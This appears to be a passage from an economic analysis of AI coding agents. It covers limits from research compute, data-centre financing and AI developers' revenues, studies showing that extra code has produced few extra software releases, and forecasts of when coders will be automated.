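The main objection to the feedback argument is that new ideas need testing, which takes computing power. A thousand AI researchers may propose a thousand ways to train a model, but a company with enough chips for ten large experiments can test only ten of them at that scale, so adding more researchers would quickly stop helping.

How quickly depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, a number for how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort with this formula:

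*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity and *γ* is the weight on compute. (When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).) If the two inputs start out equally important and compute stays fixed, extra labour raises research effort by these factors:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
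|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. Runaway acceleration with fixed compute would then require new ideas to get easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Progress would still continue under a ceiling, because research effort would stay at the higher level and every new chip would raise the ceiling.

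Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. These companies did, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

But when the researchers measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the latest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

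The same history can support both answers. Suppose calculations become ten times cheaper while the latest models become 100 times larger, so each full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If progress depends on calculations, the company is buying more of something that has become cheap, but if it depends on full-size experiments, the company is paying more for something it cannot do without.

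The data cannot show which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also has a problem. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

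Even with better data on those years, an elasticity estimated from them might not hold for automated AI researchers. The companies were increasing compute per employee, whereas automated researchers would greatly increase the labour per chip.

The history of algorithms gives the sceptics some support. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text. It recommended too little text, and Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers blamed the error partly on the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. If the most valuable methods are those whose benefits grow with scale, researchers who rely on small experiments will sometimes pick the wrong ones, however capable they are.

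On the other hand, capable researchers waste fewer experiments because they can find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and choose small tests that predict large ones well. METR's findings also fit poorly with a very low elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute initially equally important, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, but Cotra's calculation requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If AI did most of what METR thinks it did, labour has probably substituted for compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

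The need for human judgement may also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all depend on one another, some of which only people can do. Making AI cheaper gives a company more labour for the tasks AI can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which the paper describes as another possible bottleneck. By this reasoning, the weaknesses that keep agents from replacing engineers, such as choosing goals and measures poorly, would also limit how much agents can speed up the research meant to fix those weaknesses.

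Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But this finding comes from a period when compute was still growing fast, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. The current trend also already includes the help that AI gives, so that help can offset a future slowdown only if it keeps increasing. No company has yet shown that AI researchers can keep up the pace when compute for their experiments grows more slowly.

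## Will investors keep paying for the growth?

How fast compute grows over the next few years depends largely on investors. AI developers don't earn enough to pay for the data centres they want, so cloud companies, shareholders and lenders pay in advance and expect to recover the money from future customers. In late 2026 this spending is at a record high, but shares in many of the companies involved have fallen sharply.

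### How money becomes ability

A company building a data centre pays first for land, construction and a power connection, and installs the chips near the end. A new site takes two to three years, while chips for an existing building can arrive within about a year. Training a model on the chips then takes months more. Money spent in 2026 will therefore improve coding agents mostly between 2027 and 2029.

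A cut in spending would take effect after a similar delay. Suppose the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and will do so again in 2027 with chips that companies have already ordered, but investors then reduce spending on chips for 2028. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and no chips wear out, compute would multiply by these factors:

| Spending on chips from 2028 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
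|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Stays at its 2027 level | 2.50 | 1.89 | 1.70 |
| Falls by half and stays there | 2.50 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Stops | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If spending fell by half, compute would grow about 40% as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon would then double every five months instead of every 3.6 if half of progress depends on compute growth, or every nine months if all of it does. But if the current trend lasted until the start of 2028, the best agents would already have a horizon of about 500 hours, or three working months. Even after a complete stop, the existing chips would keep running and trained models would still work.

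### Record spending, partly on credit

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the 2024 total. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

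The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, and their forecasts imply another $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. Their spending has grown about 70% a year since 2024. That is very fast for such large companies, but well short of the 2.7-fold annual growth needed to quadruple the industry's compute every year.

More of the money is now borrowed. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double this year to over $305 billion. That is about two fifths of the four companies' capital spending, although the Bank may be counting other companies too. If they could no longer sell bonds or raise the money elsewhere, they would still have about $425 billion a year to spend, 1.7 times as much as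 in 2024. Losing access to the bond market would therefore be closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others. It estimates the large cloud companies' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy, and measures what the companies might have to pay rather than what they have lost.

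Financing is circular when the same company funds a project, supplies it and buys its services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, and the developer can train a larger model, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If customers arrive later, the arrangement has only brought the investment forward. If they don't, the cloud company loses both its investment and the developer's business.

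### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried about how companies were financing AI and whether it would pay. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, Dow Jones reports, before prices partly recovered. Chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

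Shares fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia down 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, down 12%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes the drop to a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and to turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee.

Falling share prices make it harder for companies to raise more money, although companies keep what they have already raised. This affects weaker companies first. EconoTimes reports that lenders have begun to charge lower-rated AI borrowers more relative to safe borrowers. OpenAI is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it is asking for.

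Anthropic, however, raised more than $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on their first day, while American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By 4 December, the shares were 45% above the offer price. Investors in late 2026 have become choosier about AI companies but are still funding them.

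### What the developers earn

Anthropic's filings and the reports about OpenAI, which is still private, describe two very different businesses:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.95 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth | about 12 times the figure a year earlier | nearly 50% more than the previous quarter |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
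| Cash | $131 billion before its listing | $130 billion |

*Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives its loss. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but renting extra compute at short notice led to a loss in the third. Its cash figure is from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (The Information) gives OpenAI's revenue, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives its loss. OpenAI's cash figure is from a source who spoke to Forlini.

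Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year in its prospectus, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes it had issued to investors had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. A company in this position could keep selling its existing models for a long time without new investors. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and at that rate its reserves would last almost three years.

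Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed but remains fast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, or about 40% a month. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which implies growth of about 15% a month since May. The two rates are only roughly comparable because annualised revenue is an informal measure. Growth of 15% a month would still multiply revenue more than fivefold in a year.

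OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and 20% below the company's expectations. According to Forlini, one reason was the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and competitors such as Google were gaining customers. Some of the revenue OpenAI had expected may therefore have gone to other developers. But Landymore reports that OpenAI's customers had also not increased their spending, which fits the limits that many companies placed on employees' AI use this year.

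Coding is important to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its share of their revenue is hard to determine. The investment site inter.capital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion in February 2026, up from $1 billion three months earlier. Anthropic's total rose from $9 billion in December to $47 billion in May, so Claude Code's share in February was between 5% and 28%. That estimate is ten months old and excludes customers who pay for Claude's tokens and use them in other coding tools. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, partly because of coding agents.

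Anthropic's revenue is less safe than it looks. Its accounts show that its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nearly half came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic's revenue looks larger than that of companies that leave out their partners' share, because Anthropic includes it. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of each payment, for example, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue without their share would be about $15 billion instead of $17 billion.

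### How much revenue would repay the outlay?

In the third quarter, the four cloud companies spent almost $8 on buildings and equipment for every dollar that Anthropic and OpenAI earned. This comparison is too harsh, because equipment earns money for several years. A fairer one asks how much cash the equipment must bring in each year. If a company invests *I*, wants a yearly return of *r* and can use the equipment for *n* years, it needs

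yearly cash = *I* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

The table takes *I* as $730 billion, the middle of the cloud companies' forecasts for 2026, and *r* as 10%. It also assumes that half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. The last column compares the result with the two developers' combined third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $108 billion a year:

| Useful life | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year | Multiple of current revenue |
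|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | $587 billion | 5.4 |
| 5 years | $193 billion | $385 billion | 3.6 |
| 8 years | $137 billion | $274 billion | 2.5 |

The two developers do not have to earn all of this. Cloud companies have other customers, Google and Meta use AI in their own products, and buildings last longer than chips. But the table covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent as much again in 2027, the middle row would rise to about seven times current revenue.

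If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, Anthropic's would have to grow about fivefold for the two to total $385 billion. That would take less than a year at 15% growth a month, or a little over two years if its revenue doubled annually. Repaying the 2026 outlay is therefore plausible even if growth slows a lot. Repaying several more years of rising investment would require AI revenue on a scale that no software product has reached. At $120 an hour, $385 billion would pay about 1.6 million engineers for a year, so coding agents could provide much of that revenue only if companies considered them worth as much as a very large number of employees.

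Anthropic has made promises that depend on such growth. Rijo reports that as of November the company had committed to buy $895.4 billion of compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

One kind of plateau could therefore lead to the other by reducing funding. If agents got better but engineers still had to check everything, companies might stop buying more of the agents' work. Revenue would fall short, investors would pay for fewer chips, and the models would improve more slowly a year or two later.

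### Falling prices and close competitors

Developers also have to earn more while the price of what they sell falls quickly. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, customers must use 13 times as much of it to keep revenue level, and about 46 times as much to raise revenue 3.6-fold. But many customers move to newer, more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls much less. This helps a developer only while its newest model is clearly better than cheaper ones.

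That advantage may not last long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that offer it compete mainly on the cost of computing. Amazon, whose marketplace sells Anthropic's models, released its own open model, Ergo, in early December.

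Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year despite such competition, perhaps because a small difference in reliability is worth a lot when an engineer has to find and correct each mistake. Cheap models threaten AI developers' profits more than they threaten the use of coding agents. Companies that employ engineers benefit from low prices, whoever pays for the training, but investors have less reason to fund the next model if competitors can offer something similar three months later.

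### The telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables for internet traffic, which grew more slowly than they had expected. Equipment makers lent these companies money to buy more equipment. Investment collapsed after 2000, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies later used their cables to carry the traffic that eventually came.

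The comparison holds for the financing, which involves heavy borrowing and suppliers that fund their own customers. It also holds for the buildings, substations and power lines, which would survive their owners' bankruptcy and could serve new chips later. But much of the fibre lay unused for years, whereas Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter that it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity.

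The comparison is weakest for the chips, which make up much of the cost. A fibre-optic cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI chip keeps its original speed while newer ones improve. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the same computing power would cost 67% of the original price after one year, 30% after three and 14% after five. The old chip is still worth running as long as its work is worth more than the electricity it uses.

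If investment collapsed, the chips already installed could therefore run coding agents cheaply for several years, and the low price might even help companies use more agents. But the chips would not give developers much spare compute ten years later, as the unused fibre gave internet companies spare capacity. Further progress would depend on better methods until investors were willing to pay for new chips.

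## Why has more code produced so little more software?

Engineers who use coding agents write several times as much code as before, but they release only slightly more software. This gap is a problem for AI developers, who need companies to buy much more of the agents' work, and it is the best evidence so far for a deployment plateau. Studies of developers and companies trace much of the gap to the steps after coding, especially review. The studies' data end between December 2025 and August 2026, before the best agents reached a time horizon of a working week.

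### Timing developers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, because the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of only an hour or two.

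METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Because the trial lost the tasks where AI saves the most time, it probably understates the benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken.

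*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks missing from the experiment probably resemble the second group, or are more extreme. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration", but METR has no firm estimate of its size.

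### From lines of code to releases

A trial like METR's measures how long a task takes, but finishing tasks faster does not guarantee more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks beyond task times to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing code and collaborating on it. A developer there saves a set of related edits as a *commit* and submits one or more commits for review as a *pull request*. When a project is ready for users, its developers package it as a numbered *release*.

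The researchers compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and return with a pull request. For each developer who adopted a tool, the researchers found a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a trace. These are the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

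| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Each column shows what one generation adds, so a developer who uses all three makes about 180% more commits. Releases rise by about 30%, not counting any effect of autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves.

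Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with a 23% rise. Busy periods therefore explain at most a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

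The percentages are averages across developers, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers but by 62% for the most active, so full-time engineers probably gain less than the averages in the table.

Part of the drop from 741% to 20% also comes from the change in units from lines of code to releases. Agents write wordy code, so line counts overstate the work done. Release counts may understate it, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix.

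App stores provide another measure of finished software. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

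Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time and attention for apps. If attention is scarce, better agents would not help much, because making apps more cheaply doesn't give people more time to use them. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

### What happens inside companies

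Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied business software directly. The August version of their paper covers 718 companies and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. They measured finished work by counting resolved tasks in Jira, a program in which teams list their work and mark each task as resolved once the code is in use.

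After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks rose so little that the change could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Companies might have been finishing bigger tasks rather than more of them, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

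The gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, probably because Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies, including engineers who hardly used the agents. The pattern is the same, however, and the company data show that work was held up in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* puts the increase in review time at 49%. Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies and that it supports his argument that agents produce code faster than developers can read it.

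In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (Merging a pull request adds its changes to the product's code.) He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer merged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

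The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain that He and colleagues attribute to AI. Their main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so they cannot determine how much of it came from better models, AI reviewers or causes unrelated to AI.

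The gains were uneven. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because productive developers use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. An online shop with a fifteen-year-old codebase should probably expect the lower figure. METR's first trial took place mostly in mature projects, which may be one reason it found a slowdown.

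### How much can unlimited code add?

If every software change needs both code and human attention, more code helps only until attention runs out. Demirer and colleagues model production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

A simplified version has one stage and gives AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight:

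output = (0.5 × *A*^(−3) + 0.5 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If *A* doubles while *H* stays at 1, output rises 21%. As *A* grows without limit, *A*^(−3) shrinks to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so unlimited AI effort adds only 26%, most of it from the first doubling.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

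| Elasticity | Most that unlimited AI effort can add |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The estimate of 0.25 is rough. Demirer and colleagues chose it, along with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output, to match how the gains from autocomplete shrink from stage to stage. They assumed the same two numbers at every stage and call the model highly stylised.

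Agents already exceed the limits that this model implies for a tool that only writes code. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise output *n* stages later by a factor of (1 − 0.75^*n*)^(−1/3). The table compares this with the measured gains from interactive agents:

| | Limit for a tool that only writes code | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 32% | 109% |
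| Pull requests | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 20% |

Either the model is wrong or, as Demirer and colleagues conclude, agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. Either way, the limits calculated from autocomplete do not apply to agents.

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic also suggests a higher elasticity, at least between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. If the elasticity were 0.3, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person would imply that AI made each hour of coding about 114 times as productive and that researchers spent only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and argues for an elasticity of at least 0.5. The argument is weaker if much of the new code is padding, and an AI company's research may differ from ordinary software work.

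The 26% limit also assumes that people keep spending the same number of hours on each step. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and half reviewing and releasing it. If agents take over all the writing and the engineers spend the freed time on review and release, *H* doubles. With unlimited code, output would then be 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 times the original level.

Agents can also take over more of the steps. If the weight on *A* stands for the share of the work that agents do, and people spend the same time as before on what remains, unlimited AI effort multiplies output by these factors:

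| Share of the work agents do | Output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.26 times |
| 90% | 2.15 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Under these assumptions, output would only about double even if agents did nine tenths of the work. So releases could rise only slightly while agents take over more and more of an engineer's job. The small rise shows that something is holding back the final product, but deployment has plateaued only if the share of work done without people has stopped rising.

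### Can agents take over review and release?

The company with the doubling target shows that this share can still rise quickly. Its developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
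| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |

Together with the growth in volume, these figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review. People still reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but increasingly approved them without comment.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and they could not tell whether the added bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. An error in the shop's nightly report could go unnoticed for months without affecting any of these measures. AI reviewers may also be too lenient, because models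 tend to favor their own work.

Human review was still a constraint. After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar changes by the same developer. The company was unusually well suited to agents because it had many new codebases and no limit on AI spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues therefore consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to an average.

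Other companies have had mixed results. *Beyond the copilot* (Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, describes some organisations that doubled productivity across large parts of their teams and others that saw little benefit or even a loss. The successful ones had changed their processes and roles and built ways to check work as fast as agents produced it. This is weak evidence that reorganising caused the gains, because McKinsey sells advice on such changes and the companies that carry them out well may already have been better run.

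Demirer gives similar advice in Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* He suggests that companies make teams smaller and put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. He expects AI to remove many of the remaining bottlenecks, except where a step depends on technical or institutional knowledge. An engineer who remembers the shop's second checkout has this kind of knowledge, so AI may take longest to replace the people who know a company's old systems best.

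Better models seem to help. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues did not find the same effect at their company, where AI users gained no more than non-users after each new model. But few developers there still worked without AI, and the comparison would miss improvements that reached everyone through automated review.

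Better tools have also increased releases more, with interactive agents adding about twice as much as autocomplete did. But both gains are small, and neither study measured how much the agents of late 2026 add to releases.

### Do companies employ fewer engineers?

The company data do not show that AI has reduced the number of engineers. Chen and Stratton estimated each company's total staff from LinkedIn profiles, found no effect from adopting agents, and ruled out a decline of more than 2.9%. They measured the number of engineers by counting those active on Jellyfish. The estimated effect on that number was also close to zero but much less precise, so a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

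Neither count comes from payroll records, and the August version of the study covers only the period through March 2026, so it does not show whether payrolls fell later in the year. A fall in payrolls would not by itself show that agents had replaced anyone, because companies also cut staff when borrowing becomes expensive or sales are disappointing. Some companies have announced layoffs that they attribute to AI, while others have announced more hiring.

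With such small gains in finished work, large job losses would be surprising. If engineers became 12% more productive and their company wanted no more software, it would need about 11% fewer of them. Chen and Stratton's engineer count is too imprecise to rule out a cut of that size. The company might instead keep everyone and build more, since most engineering teams have a long list of features and repairs they never get to.

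## What do forecasters expect, and how have their forecasts fared?

Company data cover what agents had changed by mid-2026, but for later years there are only forecasts. Many prominent forecasters expect AI to take over most research and engineering inside AI companies between 2027 and the early 2030s. Some sceptics think this will take a decade or more, and others think even very able models will spread slowly through the economy. Since 2025, forecasts of time horizons have usually been too low, while company leaders' forecasts about ordinary work have been too high.

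### What the dates refer to

Few forecasters give a date for job-level parity or full automation at ordinary companies. Most define milestones for AI companies, where they expect the change to come first. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers might still be useful at that point. For example, a company whose agents did nine tenths of the work might keep the agents if forced to choose, but prefer to keep both.

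Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Ajeya Cotra of METR use a similar comparison. They say AI has reached *parity* in a field when an employer would do better to fire all its workers in that field than to go back to the AI of 2020. A stricter milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. AI that met this milestone would also have reached job-level parity in software.

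### How the AI Futures Project reaches an automated coder

The group's original model used METR's time horizons and had to assume what horizon an automated coder needs and whether each doubling is easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that the assumption about doublings alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

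In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every *D* months, the wait for an automated coder is

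*D* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder required an uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Other estimates of current uplift give these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
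|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second developer trial | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same trial | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April | Autumn 2027 |

The extra speed in the bottom row is 75 times that in the top row, but the dates are only two and a half years apart. The doubling time affects the dates more. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's own date would move to early 2030. His five-month estimate rests partly on two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in the first and 4 in the second, seven months later. The first figure was a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second was an average from a different survey, so they are a poor basis for a trend.

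The method also assumes that agents will eventually be able to do every part of coding. If they could never do the work that takes up a tenth of engineers' coding time, uplift would stay below the 20 that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs. The AI Futures Project considers such a permanent limit unrealistic. People who expect a capability plateau think some coding work is likely to stay beyond agents' abilities, at least for many years.

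All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and the group concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

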